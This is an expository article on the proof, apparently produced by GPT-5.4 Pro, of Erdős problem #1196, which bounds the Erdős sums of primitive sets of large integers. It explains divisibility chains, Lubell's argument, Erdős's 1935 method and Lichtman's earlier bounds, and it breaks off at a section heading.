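# How GPT-5.4 Pro's proof of Erdős problem #1196 works

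## What Erdős problem #1196 asks

In April 2026 OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 Pro proved a conjecture about whole numbers that Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi had posed in the 1960s. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, gave the model the problem in a single prompt without knowing the problem's history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The conjecture is number 1196 in an online catalogue of Erdős's questions. Bloom now marks it as proved in the catalogue entry, *Erdős Problem #1196*, and notes that the argument has been verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

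The conjecture concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Each such set has a weight, and the conjecture puts an upper limit on that weight when all the set's members are large.

### Primitive sets

A set of positive whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The primes are the standard example, since a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself. The set {6, 10, 15} is also primitive, even though any two of its members share a prime factor. For any x, the integers from x+1 to 2x form a primitive set, because the smallest larger multiple of any member is its double, which is above 2x.

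The idea of a primitive set grew out of a much older classification of numbers. *Erdős and primitive sets* (Pomerance, 2019) begins with the Pythagoreans, who compared each number with the sum of its proper divisors. For 12 that sum is 1+2+3+4+6 = 16, which is more than 12, so 12 is abundant. For 6 the sum is exactly 6, so 6 is perfect. Any multiple of an abundant or perfect number is also abundant or perfect, so the whole class consists of the multiples of its minimal members (6, 20, 28, 70, 88 and so on). None of these divides another, so they form a primitive set. In 1934 Erdős used that set to show by elementary means that abundant and perfect numbers make up a definite positive share of the whole numbers. He kept studying primitive sets for the rest of his life.

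Counting is an awkward way to measure how large a primitive set is, because the set's share of the integers up to N can vary widely as N grows. The integers from x+1 to 2x form a primitive set that makes up half of the integers up to 2x. In 1934 Abram Besicovitch joined widely spaced blocks of this kind, leaving out multiples of earlier members, into infinite primitive sets whose share keeps returning to nearly one half. Felix Behrend and Erdős proved a year later that the share has to fall back towards zero in between. Erdős, Sárközi and Szemerédi recalled in *On divisibility properties of sequences of integers*, their survey for a 1968 colloquium in Debrecen, that Besicovitch's result had greatly surprised Erdős, who had thought it reasonable to guess that the share always tends to zero.

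### The Erdős sum

A weighted sum behaves much better. For a set A of whole numbers greater than 1, the Erdős sum is

f(A) = the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a of A,

where log is the natural logarithm. Erdős proved in 1935 that a single constant bounds f(A) for every primitive set, finite or infinite.

The weight 1/(a log a) lies close to the border between weights that are too heavy for this problem and weights that are too light. The weight 1/a is too heavy, because the primes form a primitive set and their reciprocals already add up to infinity. A weight such as 1/a^1.1 is too light, because its sum over all the integers is finite, so any set of large numbers has a small sum whether or not it is primitive. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) points out that 1/(a log a) is the derivative of log log a, so the integers from x to y have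 a combined weight of about log log y − log log x. That grows without limit as y grows, but extremely slowly (log log of 10^100 is only about 5.4). The sum over all integers is therefore infinite, but primitivity keeps the sum over any primitive set finite.

A few values give a feeling for the scale.

- The set {2} has the sum 1/(2 log 2), about 0.721. No other single number weighs as much.
- For {6, 10, 15} the three terms are 0.093, 0.043 and 0.025, which add up to about 0.161.
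- The thousand integers from 1,001 to 2,000 together give about 0.096, less than {6, 10, 15}.
- The primes give 1.6366, of which 2, 3 and 5 alone supply about 1.149.

A primitive set can have many elements and still have a small Erdős sum. No primitive set of integers up to 2,000 has more elements than the block from 1,001 to 2,000, yet the Erdős sum of that block is only about 0.1. For the block from x+1 to 2x, the sum is roughly log 2/log x, which tends to 0 as x grows.

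### The conjecture and the bound now proved

The conjecture says that for every positive number ε, however small, there is an x such that every primitive set A with all its members at least x has f(A) < 1 + ε. Number theorists write this more briefly: if every member of A is at least x, then

f(A) ≤ 1 + o(1) as x tends to infinity.

The symbol o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to 0 at an unspecified rate. Here the quantity may depend on x but not on A, and that restriction makes the problem difficult. For any fixed infinite primitive set, the sum over the members that are at least x tends to 0 as x grows, because the full sum is finite. But the conjectured bound must hold for all primitive sets above x at once, including sets built specifically for that x.

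Alexeev and colleagues, a group of eight that includes Price and the mathematician Terence Tao, state the result in a stronger form:

f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x).

The notation O(1/log x) means a quantity no larger than a fixed multiple of 1/log x, with the same multiple for every x and every A. Squaring x halves 1/log x, and so halves the permitted excess over 1. For example, 1/log x is about 0.072 when x is a million and about 0.036 when x is a trillion. This rate is slow, but the original conjecture didn't specify one, and the best earlier bound for sets of large numbers was about 1.399.

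The number 1 in these statements is about the total weight of all the integers from x to x^e, where e is 2.718..., because log log(x^e) − log log x is exactly 1. For x = 1,000, this range runs from 1,000 to roughly 143 million. A primitive set above x may spread over the whole infinite range beyond x, but its total weight can be at most slightly more than that of all the integers from x to x^e.

### Why the limit cannot be lower than 1

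The blocks and the primes above x both have Erdős sums far below 1 when x is large. For the primes, the sum is about 1/log x, which is only about 0.07 when x is a million. The sums do approach 1 for the layers N_k as k increases, where N_k is the set of all numbers with exactly k prime factors, counting repeats. N_1 is the primes, and N_2 begins 4, 6, 9, 10, 14, 15. Each layer is primitive, because a proper multiple of a number has more prime factors than the number. The smallest member of N_k is 2^k, so every member exceeds any given x once k is large enough.

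Lichtman (2019), in *Almost primes and the Banks-Martin conjecture*, computed the Erdős sums of the first twenty layers and proved that f(N_k) tends to 1. A selection of the values, rounded to five places:

| k | Smallest member of N_k | f(N_k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.63662 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.14482 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.03084 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.99734 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.98888 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.98875 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.99102 |
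| 10 | 1,024 | 0.99715 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.99976 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.99999 |

A rough calculation, which Lichtman makes rigorous, explains why the limit is 1. Write y for log log t. Among the integers near a large number t, the proportion with exactly k+1 prime factors is approximately

y^k e^(−y) / k!,

times a correction that is close to 1 where it matters. This is the Poisson distribution, the usual law for counts of rare independent events. Because the weight 1/(t log t) is the derivative of log log t, the integers in a short stretch of length dy on the y scale weigh dy in total. The Erdős sum of the layer N_(k+1) is therefore close to the integral of y^k e^(−y)/k! over all positive y, and that integral equals 1 for every k.

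The same calculation shows where a layer's weight is concentrated. The Poisson expression peaks at y = k, where t is about e^(e^k). For the seventh layer, whose smallest member is 128, that number has about 176 digits. Computing these sums term by term is impractical because, even for N_4, the numbers up to 10^12 account for less than half of the total. Lichtman obtained the table by rewriting the sums as integrals of functions related to the Riemann zeta function, which computers can evaluate quickly.

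How close the layers come to 1 is also known. Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong (2023), in *On Erdős sums of almost primes*, proved that

f(N_k) = 1 − (c + o(1)) k² 2^(−k), with c about 0.0656.

Here o(1) is a quantity that tends to 0 as k grows, but it is still far from negligible for the layers in the table. At k = 20, 0.0656 k² 2^(−k) is about 0.000025, while the true shortfall is about 0.0000145. The formula shows that for large k the shortfall is positive and roughly halves each time k increases by 1.

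So the layers approach 1 from below. The sums f(N_k) reach their minimum at k = 6, and *Monotonicity of Erdős sums* (Padhi, 2026) proves that they rise at every step from there on. William Banks and Greg Martin had conjectured in 2013 that the sums decrease at every step, as they do in the first six rows of the table. The rise is due to the prime 2, since the sums fall at every step towards 1/2 if only the odd members of each layer are kept.

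Let M(x) be the least upper bound of f(A) over all primitive sets A whose members are at least x. Problem #1196 concerns only the limit of M(x) as x grows. Raising x excludes some sets and admits no new ones, so M(x) never increases. For any x, all layers from some point on contain only numbers above x, and their sums tend to 1, so M(x) is at least 1. By the 2026 theorem, M(x) is at most 1 + O(1/log x), so it tends to 1.

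### How #1196 differs from the Erdős primitive set conjecture

Problem #1196 is easy to confuse with the more famous Erdős primitive set conjecture, #164 in Bloom's catalogue, which is the claim that no primitive set has a larger Erdős sum than the primes. In the notation above, this means M(2) = 1.6366. That conjecture puts no lower limit on the size of the members, whereas #1196 is about how M(x) behaves as x goes to infinity. Lichtman's *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture* (2022) settled #164 four years before GPT-5.4 Pro settled #1196. The new method has since given a shorter proof of #164.

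An upper bound of 1.6366 for all primitive sets helps little with sets of large numbers, where the answer is 1. The two problems also differ in how much small numbers matter. In #164 the small primes decide the outcome, and the margin is thin. Lichtman notes that if log a in the weight is replaced by log a + h, with h a fixed number, the primes no longer give the largest sum once h reaches about 1.04. In #1196 the largest possible sum would still tend to 1 after this change, because adding 1.04 to log a hardly changes it when a is very large.

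### When the conjecture dates from

Sources disagree on the year because Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi published two papers under the same title. Alexeev and colleagues give 1966 in their abstract, while Lichtman gives 1968.

In *On divisibility properties of sequences of integers* (1966), Erdős, Sárközy (then spelled Sárközi) and Szemerédi asked how long a divisibility chain one can always find inside a sufficiently dense set. A divisibility chain is a sequence, such as 1, 2, 4, 12, in which each number divides the next. That question is now #1217. The bound for primitive sets of large numbers, which is the subject of #1196, is not in the 1966 paper but in the Debrecen survey of 1968. The survey was printed in 1970, according to the entry *On divisibility properties of sequences of integers* in the reviewing database Zentralblatt MATH. Alexeev and colleagues also cite the 1970 volume for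 #1196.

In the Debrecen survey, Erdős and colleagues also put #1196 forward as a step towards a theorem about chains. Their chain question was still open, and they wrote that an answer would probably follow from a bound of 1 + ε on primitive sets of large numbers.

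## How a random chain of divisors limits a primitive set

The proof of #1196 relies on the fact that a divisibility chain and a primitive set have at most one number in common. In a chain such as 1, 2, 4, 12, the smaller of any two numbers divides the larger, so a primitive set, in which no member divides another, can't contain both.

A single chain limits a primitive set very little. From 1, 2, 4, 12 one learns only that a primitive set contains at most one of those four numbers. The fact becomes much more useful when the chain is random. Suppose some random procedure produces a divisibility chain, and write h(n) for the probability that the chain passes through n, which is the hitting probability of n. The chain cannot pass through two different members of a primitive set A, so these events exclude one another and their probabilities add up. Their sum is the probability that the chain meets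 A at all:

the sum of h(a) over all members a of A is at most 1.

This holds for every primitive set. To bound a sum of weights w(n) over such a set, one looks for a random chain whose probability h(n) of hitting n is at least w(n)/M for every n, where M is a constant. The weights of the members of any primitive set then add up to at most M.

### Markov chains that move down through divisors

The word "chain" has two meanings here. A divisibility chain is a sequence of numbers in which each divides the next. A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on where it is now. If a Markov chain always moves from a number to one of its divisors, each run produces a divisibility chain, listed from largest to smallest.

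Alexeev and colleagues describe such a process by its transition probabilities. P(n → m) is the probability that a process at n moves to m in one step, and for each n these probabilities add up to 1. Every move leads to a proper divisor, except at an absorbing state, where the process stays forever. The usual absorbing state is 1, which has no proper divisors. Since each move before absorption at least halves the number, a run that starts at a million reaches 1 in at most 19 steps and never visits a number above 1 twice.

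Hitting probabilities follow from a recursion. To pass through n, the process must either start there or arrive in one step from a multiple nq, where q is at least 2. If b(n) is the probability of starting at n, then for every n above 1

h(n) = b(n) + the sum over q ≥ 2 of h(nq) P(nq → n).

Only multiples of n appear on the right-hand side, so one can start with the largest numbers and work down. The recursion requires the Markov property, which means that the share of runs that go from nq to n doesn't depend on how they reached nq.

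### The divisors of 30

Take a process that starts at 30 and at each step divides by one of the remaining primes, chosen with equal probability. From 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 it moves to 15, 10 or 6, so it hits each of these with probability 1/3. From 6 it moves to 3 or 2 with probability 1/2 each, and similarly from 10 and 15. It can reach 2 from 6 or from 10, and the recursion gives

h(2) = 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

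By the same calculation h(3) and h(5) are also 1/3. The process then moves to 1 and stays there.

For the primitive set {6, 10, 15}, the hitting probabilities add up to exactly 1, because every run passes through exactly one of the three numbers. The same is true of {2, 3, 5}. For {2, 15} the total is only 2/3, because two of the six equally likely runs (30, 10, 5, 1 and 30, 6, 3, 1) miss both 2 and 15. No other divisor of 30 can be added to {2, 15} while keeping it primitive, since each one either divides 15 or is a multiple of 2. So a primitive set's total can be below the bound given by a particular random chain even when the set can't be enlarged.

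### Starting from many numbers at once

One starting point, 30, is enough for the divisors of 30, but the whole numbers above x have no common multiple, so for #1196 the process has to start from many numbers. Alexeev and colleagues give each starting number n a mass b(n), and the masses need not add up to 1. The recursion stays the same, but h(n) is now a hitting mass, the total mass that passes through n. For every primitive set that avoids the absorbing states, the hitting masses of its members add up to at most the total starting mass.

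For example, suppose we put a mass of 2 at 30 and a mass of 1 at 12, and again divide by a random prime at each step. Half of the mass at 12 goes to 6 and half to 4. One third of the mass at 30 goes to each of 6, 10 and 15. So 6 receives 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6, which is too large to be a probability, while 10 and 15 receive 2/3 each and 4 receives 1/2. The hitting masses of the primitive set {4, 6, 10, 15} add up to 3, the total starting mass.

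### Lubell's proof of Sperner's theorem

The example with 30 is the smallest interesting case of an argument that was already 60 years old in 2026. Replace 30 by a product of N different primes. Each divisor then corresponds to a subset of the N primes, and one divisor divides another exactly when its subset lies inside the other's. After N − k steps the process is at a divisor with k primes, and by symmetry all such divisors are equally likely. Their number is the binomial coefficient C(N, k), the number of ways to choose k things from N, so the process hits each of them with probability 1/C(N, k). Since the hitting probabilities add up to at most 1,

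the sum of 1/C(N, k(a)) over all members a of A is at most 1,

where k(a) is the number of primes in a. This is the LYM inequality. The initials stand for David Lubell, Koichi Yamamoto and Lev Meshalkin, who discovered it independently in 1966, 1954 and 1963 respectively, according to the website Theorem of the Day.

Lubell's version, *A Short Proof of Sperner's Lemma* (1966), counts chains and doesn't mention probability. There are N! full chains, which add one element at a time from the empty set up to all N elements, and k!(N − k)! of them pass through a given subset of size k. The hitting probability is therefore k!(N − k)!/N! = 1/C(N, k). For example, the number 30 has 3! = 6 full chains of divisors, and 2! × 1! = 2 of them pass through 6.

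Emanuel Sperner's theorem of 1928 follows. The binomial coefficient C(N, k) is largest when k = ⌊N/2⌋, so each member of A contributes at least 1/C(N, ⌊N/2⌋), and A has at most C(N, ⌊N/2⌋) members. For example, the product of the first ten primes, 6,469,693,230, has 1,024 divisors, and no primitive set among them has more than C(10, 5) = 252 members. The divisors with exactly five prime factors reach that limit.

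Alexeev and colleagues describe their arguments as generalisations of Lubell's. In the new problem, the set is drawn from all the whole numbers above x instead of the divisors of one number, and its size is measured by adding up the weight 1/(a log a) for each member a instead of counting the members.

### Every true bound has a random chain that proves it

This method can reach the best possible bound for every choice of weights. If the weights of the members of every primitive set add up to at most M, then one can distribute a total mass of at most M over divisibility chains so that the chains through each n carry a mass of at least w(n). This is called chain/antichain duality. An antichain is a set in which no two members are comparable under a given ordering, and primitive sets are the antichains of divisibility.

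A small case with the Erdős weights shows what such a distribution looks like. Among the divisors of 30 greater than 1, the primitive set {2, 3, 5} has the Erdős sum 1.149. These three chains prove that no other primitive set does better:

| Chain | Mass on the chain | Erdős weights of its members |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 6, 2 | 0.721 | 0.010, 0.093, 0.721 |
| 15, 3 | 0.303 | 0.025, 0.303 |
| 10, 5 | 0.124 | 0.043, 0.124 |

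Every divisor greater than 1 lies on a chain whose mass is at least the divisor's weight. A primitive set has at most one member on each chain, so its Erdős sum is at most 1.149, the total of three terms that round to 0.721, 0.303 and 0.124.

The general proof has two parts. The first is a theorem from Stanley's *Two Poset Polytopes* (1986) about assigning a value g(n) ≥ 0 to each number in a finite set so that the values along any chain add up to at most 1. For example, we can assign 1 to the members of a primitive set and 0 to all other numbers. We can also assign 1/4 to each of the eight divisors of 30, since no chain of these divisors has more than four members. Stanley's theorem implies that every such assignment is a weighted average of the 0-and-1 assignments given by primitive sets. The second example is the average of those given by {1}, {2, 3, 5}, {6, 10, 15} and {30}.

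A short argument for this uses a quantity from the same paper. Let T(n) be the largest total of g along any chain whose largest member is n. For each n, mark the interval of length g(n) from T(n) − g(n) to T(n) on the line from 0 to 1. If m is a proper divisor of n, adding n to the best chain for m shows that T(n) is at least T(m) + g(n), so n's interval begins at or after the end of m's. Now pick a random point between 0 and 1. The numbers whose intervals contain that point form a primitive set, and each n belongs to it with probability g(n).

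The second part uses linear programming duality. If the weights in every primitive set add up to at most M, then by Stanley's theorem the sum of w(n)g(n) is at most M for every permitted assignment g. This linear inequality follows from the conditions that each g(n) is at least 0 and that g adds up to at most 1 along each chain. By Farkas's lemma, a basic result on linear inequalities, one can therefore derive it by multiplying those conditions by non-negative numbers and adding them. The multipliers of the chain inequalities are the required masses. They total at most M, and those of the chains through n add up to at least w(n). A compactness argument, which Tao calls standard in a May 2026 blog post about #1196, extends the result from finite sets to infinite ones.

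The question predates Stanley's paper. Schrijver's *A Note on David Lubell's Article "Local Matchings in the Function Space of a Partial Order"* (1977) characterised the non-negative weights that sum to at most 1 on every antichain, and used the result to prove theorems of Lubell.

### What kind of chain #1196 needs

By duality, #1196 is true exactly when, for large x, mass can be distributed over chains so that the total is 1 + o(1) and the chains containing each n ≥ x have a combined mass of at least 1/(n log n). To prove the conjecture, it is therefore enough to find one suitable distribution for each large x, instead of dealing with every primitive set above x. But duality doesn't provide a way to find it. A computer could in principle solve the linear program for a finite list of numbers, but the conjecture needs a construction that works for every large x, with no upper limit on the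 numbers involved.

The duality theorem doesn't require the random chain to come from a Markov chain, but on a finite set of numbers we can assume it does without losing generality. Given any distribution of mass over chains, we can extend each chain down to 1 if necessary, then define a process that moves from n to m with probability equal to the share of the mass through n that goes next to m. By the recursion, this process has the same hitting masses as the original distribution. A Markov chain is also far easier to describe, because we need to specify only the starting masses and a rule for each step.

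The required masses leave very little slack. The Erdős sums of the layers N_k tend to 1, and for large k the whole layer lies above x. If the total mass is 1 + o(1), almost all of it must pass through each such layer, and the hitting masses there can exceed the Erdős weights by only o(1) in total. Good hitting masses for typical numbers are therefore not enough if too much mass is wasted elsewhere.

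Lubell's rule of removing a random prime wastes mass in this way. Suppose that the multiples of n already have hitting masses equal to their Erdős weights. The mass that then flows into n is roughly 1/(n log n) multiplied by

log log n / (ω(n) + 1),

where ω(n) is the number of different primes that divide n. A typical large number has about log log n different prime factors, so for typical numbers the ratio is close to 1. But a prime receives about (log log n)/2 times its weight, which is too much once n is very large, and a number with twice the usual count of prime factors receives only about half of its weight. A comment on Bloom's page for the problem also notes that this process comes nowhere near preserving 1/(n log n).

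The hitting masses need to depend on the size of n and hardly at all on how n factorises, so the rule for choosing which factor to remove is decisive. Erdős's 1935 argument amounts to always removing the largest prime factor, while the von Mangoldt chain in the 2026 proof removes a factor chosen at random, with a bias towards large primes.

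## The standard approach since 1935 and the constant it loses

Most earlier upper bounds for Erdős sums build on a three-page note that Erdős published in 1935. For primitive sets of large numbers, its argument gives a bound of about 1.781, but the correct value is 1. Lichtman lowered the bound to about 1.399 in 2022.

### Erdős's argument

For a whole number a greater than 1, write P(a) for its largest prime factor. Let L_a be the set of all multiples ab where b has no prime factor below P(a). This set includes a itself, since b can be 1. For a = 6, P(a) is 3, so b can be any odd number and L_6 begins 6, 18, 30, 42. For a = 10, P(a) is 5, so b cannot be divisible by 2 or 3, and L_10 begins 10, 50, 70, 110.

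If a and a' are different members of a primitive set, L_a and L_a' have no number in common. Suppose n belongs to both, and list the prime factors of n in increasing order, with repeats. Then n = ab, where every prime factor of b is at least as large as every prime factor of a, so a is the product of the first few primes on the list. The same is true of a', so one of the two divides the other, which can't happen in a primitive set. For example, 90 = 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 belongs only to L_2, L_6, L_18 and L_90, and each of the numbers 2, 6, 18 and 90 divides the next.

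The density of a family is the proportion of the integers up to N that belong to it, in the limit as N grows. One integer in every a is a multiple of a. Half of the possible values of b are odd, two thirds of those are not multiples of 3, and so on up to P(a). So

density of L_a = (1/a) × the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below P(a).

This gives 1/12 for a = 6, 1/30 for a = 10 and 1/45 for a = 15. Since the families don't overlap, their densities add up to at most 1 for every primitive set. For {6, 10, 15} the total is 5/36, or about 0.139.

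Erdős proved this inequality by counting in *Note on sequences of integers no one of which is divisible by any other* (1935). He used the sieve of Eratosthenes to show that the number of integers up to N in each family is at least its density times N, minus an error that doesn't depend on N. If the densities of finitely many families added up to more than 1, then for large N the families would together contain more than N of the first N integers. Erdős required the prime factors of b to be strictly larger than P(a), which makes the densities slightly smaller. The tidier version, which also allows P(a) as a factor of b, appears in the slides of Pomerance's lecture *The Erdős conjecture on primitive sets* (2018).

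### Mertens' product theorem and the bound of 1.781

To get from these densities to the Erdős sum, we need to know how large the product over primes is. Franz Mertens answered this in 1874. His product theorem says that

the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below y is (e^(−γ) + o(1)) / log y,

where γ = 0.5772... is Euler's constant, the limit of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n − log n. The number e^(−γ) is about 0.561, and its reciprocal e^γ is about 1.781. For y = 100 the product is 0.1203, and e^(−γ)/log y is 0.1219.

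The constant is easier to understand from the reciprocal of the product. Each factor 1/(1 − 1/p) equals 1 + 1/p + 1/p² + ..., and multiplying these series together gives the sum of 1/m over all m whose prime factors are all below y. The numbers m below y contribute about log y. Larger numbers with only small prime factors, such as high powers of 2, contribute about 0.781 log y more.

By Mertens' theorem, the density of L_a is about e^(−γ)/(a log P(a)). Since the densities add up to at most 1, the sum of 1/(a log P(a)) over a primitive set is at most about e^γ. And because P(a) is at most a, each term 1/(a log a) of the Erdős sum is at most 1/(a log P(a)). For primitive sets whose members are all at least x, it follows that

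f(A) ≤ e^γ + o(1), which is about 1.781.

Mertens' approximation is inaccurate when P(a), the largest prime factor of a, is small, which can happen even if a is large. But a composite number a is at least 2P(a), and estimates by Barkley Rosser and Lowell Schoenfeld from 1962 imply that 1/log(2y) is always less than e^γ times the product over primes below y. So 1/(a log a) is less than e^γ times the density of L_a for every composite a, with no error term.

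Erdős didn't work out the constant in 1935, because any finite value was enough to show that a primitive set's share of the integers up to N falls below any fixed positive δ for infinitely many N. If the share stayed above δ for all large N, the Erdős sum up to N would grow at least as fast as δ log log N, so the full sum would be infinite.

The loss occurs when the argument replaces log P(a) with the larger log a. The two are equal when a is prime. For a = 2^20, about a million, log a is 20 times log P(a), so the argument bounds the term by 20 times its actual value.

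### The same argument as a Markov chain

The downward chain behind the 1935 argument always divides a number by its largest prime factor, so from 12 it moves to 4, then 2, then 1. Alexeev and colleagues call it the Mertens chain. Every transition has probability 1, so only the starting number can be random.

The family L_a consists of exactly the starting numbers whose chains pass through a. For instance, the chain from 90 is 90, 18, 6, 2, 1, and 90 belongs to the families of 90, 18, 6 and 2. If we choose the starting number at random from the integers up to a very large N, the chain passes through a with probability close to the density of L_a. By Erdős's inequality, these probabilities add up to at most 1 over the members of a primitive set.

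A weight on the whole numbers is invariant for a chain if one step reproduces it, meaning that the mass arriving at each n from its multiples equals the weight of n. For the largest-prime chain, an invariant weight is

(e^γ/n) × the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below P(n).

This is e^γ times the density of L_n, or about 1/(n log P(n)) when P(n) is large. To check that it is invariant, we add up the mass n receives. This comes only from the numbers nq with q a prime that is at least P(n), and each of these sends all its mass to n. The product of (1 − 1/p) over primes p below q, multiplied by 1/q, is the proportion of integers whose smallest prime factor is q. Summing over all primes q ≥ P(n) gives the proportion of integers with no prime factor below P(n). This is the product in the weight of n, so n receives exactly its own weight.

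The smaller P(n) is, the more primes q can feed mass into n. Numbers of nearly the same size can therefore receive very different amounts:

| n | Prime factors | Erdős weight 1/(n log n) | Weight from the largest-prime chain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 61 | 0.00399 | 0.00391 | 0.98 |
| 62 | 2 × 31 | 0.00391 | 0.00454 | 1.16 |
| 63 | 3 × 3 × 7 | 0.00383 | 0.00754 | 1.97 |
| 64 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 0.00376 | 0.02783 | 7.41 |

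The layers N_k show how much mass the chain wastes overall. The chain removes one prime factor at a time, so from any starting number with at least k prime factors, it passes through exactly one member of N_k. Almost all integers have at least k prime factors, so the whole mass of e^γ passes through each layer. But the Erdős sums of the layers tend to 1, so for large k the members of N_k together receive about 1.781 times the mass required.

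### L-primitive sets

Erdős used only the fact that the families L_a don't overlap, which is also true of some sets that are not primitive, so a more careful estimate of the same sum would not fix the argument. Lichtman calls a set L-primitive if no member belongs to the family of another member. Equivalently, the largest-prime chain from one member never passes through another.

The set {3, 6} is L-primitive, although 3 divides 6. The family of 3 consists of the odd multiples of 3, and the family of 6 contains only even numbers, so the two are disjoint. The chain from 6 goes to 2 and then to 1. It passes through 2 but not 3, so {2, 6} is not L-primitive. The 1935 argument works for {3, 6} exactly as it would for a primitive set, because it does not use the fact that 3 divides 6.

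Erdős's bound of e^γ + o(1) therefore holds for all L-primitive sets of large numbers, and Lichtman showed that it is the best possible for these sets. His construction uses numbers that consist mostly of one large prime. For a small positive number v, he takes the numbers mp above x in which p is prime, all prime factors of m are smaller than p, and m is at most p^v. A 1977 theorem of J. D. Bovey implies that the largest-prime chain from almost every starting number meets at least one of them. He then keeps only those from which the chain meets no smaller number of this form above x.

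The remaining numbers form an L-primitive set, and the densities of their families add up to 1. For each member a, log a is at most (1 + v) log P(a), so replacing log P(a) with log a reduces each term of the sum by a factor of at most 1 + v. The Erdős sum is therefore at least about e^γ/(1 + v), which is as close to e^γ as we like if v is small enough. The set is far from primitive, because it contains both p and 2p for every prime p above x, the same pattern as 3 and 6.

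So a proof that uses the primitivity of A only through the largest-prime chain can't give a limit below 1.781, because the same proof would apply to L-primitive sets. The analogue of #164 also fails for L-primitive sets. Lichtman found that their Erdős sums can approach about 1.805, compared with 1.6366 for the primes. Further progress on either problem had to use more of the primitivity condition than the largest-prime chain does.

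### Numerical bounds before 2022

Erdős proposed #164 at a seminar in Limoges in the 1980s, and several people then tried to find good numerical bounds. Lichtman and Pomerance (2018) give the history in *The Erdős conjecture for primitive sets*. Erdős and Zhenxiang Zhang used the 1935 argument to obtain an upper bound of 2.886, which Robin improved to 2.77. Erdős and Zhang first published both bounds in 1993, in a paper where they also obtained 1.84 by a different method.

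Zhang also proved two special cases of the conjecture. In 1991 he settled it for primitive sets whose members have at most four prime factors, counting repeats. In 1993 he showed that each layer N_k with k at least 2 has a smaller Erdős sum than the primes.

Lichtman and Pomerance proved that f(A) is less than e^γ for every primitive set. This constant was implicit in the 1935 argument for large numbers, but small primes cause difficulties. For example, the Erdős weight of 7 is about 8% larger than e^γ times the density of L_7. A 1995 paper by Clark claimed the bound e^γ for all primitive sets, but Lichtman and Pomerance considered its argument incomplete. Pomerance credits Clark with the case where every member is composite.

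They also came close to proving #164 by sorting the members of A by their smallest prime factor q. If q is not in A, the members with smallest prime factor q have a combined Erdős sum less than e^γ times the density of L_q. The conjecture would follow if this bound never exceeded the weight of q, 1/(q log q). By Mertens' theorem the two quantities are asymptotically equal, so which is larger depends on tiny fluctuations in the distribution of the primes. The bound is small enough for all odd primes up to about two billion, but it is too large for q = 2 and for infinitely many larger primes. Lowering it by any fixed percentage would have been enough for the large primes.

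### Lichtman's use of the second-largest prime

Lichtman posted a proof of #164 in February 2022 and published it in 2023. In remarks that appear in the University of Seville's *Erdös primitive set conjecture*, he explained that the 1935 argument may lose something in two steps. One step replaces log P(a) with log a. The other bounds the total density by 1, even though the families L_a may leave many integers uncovered. Lichtman showed that for a primitive set of composite numbers, at least one of these steps always loses a substantial amount.

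To measure the first loss, we write a as P(a)^(1+v), so v is 0 if a is prime and 1 if a/P(a) is as large as P(a). Since log a = (1 + v) log P(a), we can multiply Erdős's estimate for the term by 1/(1 + v). This halves the estimate when v = 1 but barely reduces it when v is close to 0.

For small v, Lichtman used primitivity a second time. For example, v is about 0.15 when a = 202 = 2 × 101. A primitive set that contains 202 can't contain 404, 606 or 1,010, although an L-primitive set can. The families of these multiples can therefore be used to cover more of the integers. The hard part is showing that they don't overlap with the families of other members of A.

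Suppose every member a of A is composite and smaller than P(a)^(1+v), for a fixed v between 0 and 1. Let q be the second-largest prime factor of a, and let c be 1 or any product of primes that are at least q but smaller than q^(1/√v). Lichtman's key lemma is that no two of the families L_ac, for all members a and all such c, share a number.

For example, take v = 0.16 and a = 202. Then q = 2 and q^(1/√v) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7, so c can be any product of 2s, 3s and 5s. The family of 202c has 1/c times the density of L_202. Adding up 1/c over all these products gives 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 = 3.75, so the families for 202 together have 3.75 times the density of L_202. For larger q, Mertens' theorem gives a factor close to 1/√v, which is 2.5 for this v. The enlarged families still have a total density of at most 1, so the original densities add up to at most about √v.

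The square root comes from the proof that the families don't overlap. If L_ac and L_a'c' had a number in common, then one of the products, say a'c', would consist of the smallest prime factors of the other. There are two main cases:

- If a'c' ends before the primes of c begin, then a' divides a, which contradicts primitivity.
- If a'c' ends among the primes of c, then its largest prime, P(a'), is smaller than q^(1/√v). But the second-largest prime q' of a' is smaller than P(a')^v, and the primes of c' are smaller than q'^(1/√v). Together these bounds force P(a') to be larger than q^(1/√v), a contradiction.

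The gap between q' and P(a') corresponds to an exponent of 1/v. The proof has to divide this gap between the two multipliers c and c', giving each an exponent of 1/√v. Lichtman notes that a larger exponent would improve the final bound, but that this argument doesn't allow one.

It remains to combine the two savings. Members with exponent at most v have a total density of at most about √v, and each term comes with a factor of 1/(1 + v). Because this factor decreases as v grows, the worst case has as much density as possible at small values of v. The density between v and v + dv is then dv/(2√v), and Erdős's bound is multiplied by

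the integral of 1/(2√v (1 + v)) from v = 0 to v = 1.

With s = √v, this becomes the integral of 1/(1 + s²) from 0 to 1, which is π/4, or about 0.785. The primes above x contribute almost nothing to the Erdős sum when x is large, so nearly the whole sum comes from composite numbers. For primitive sets of large numbers this gives

f(A) ≤ e^γ × π/4 + o(1), which is about 1.399.

To reach the conjectured limit of 1, the factor π/4 would have to fall to e^(−γ), about 0.561.

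The factor π/4 was enough for #164. If an odd prime q is not in A, the members with smallest prime factor q have a combined Erdős sum below 0.901/(q log q), so replacing them all with q increases the sum. The prime 2 required a separate calculation, which shows that every primitive set without 2 has an Erdős sum below 1.60. For the primes, neither step of Erdős's argument loses anything, because P(p) equals p and their families cover every integer greater than 1. Lichtman sees this as the reason the primes have the largest sum.

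### The k largest primes

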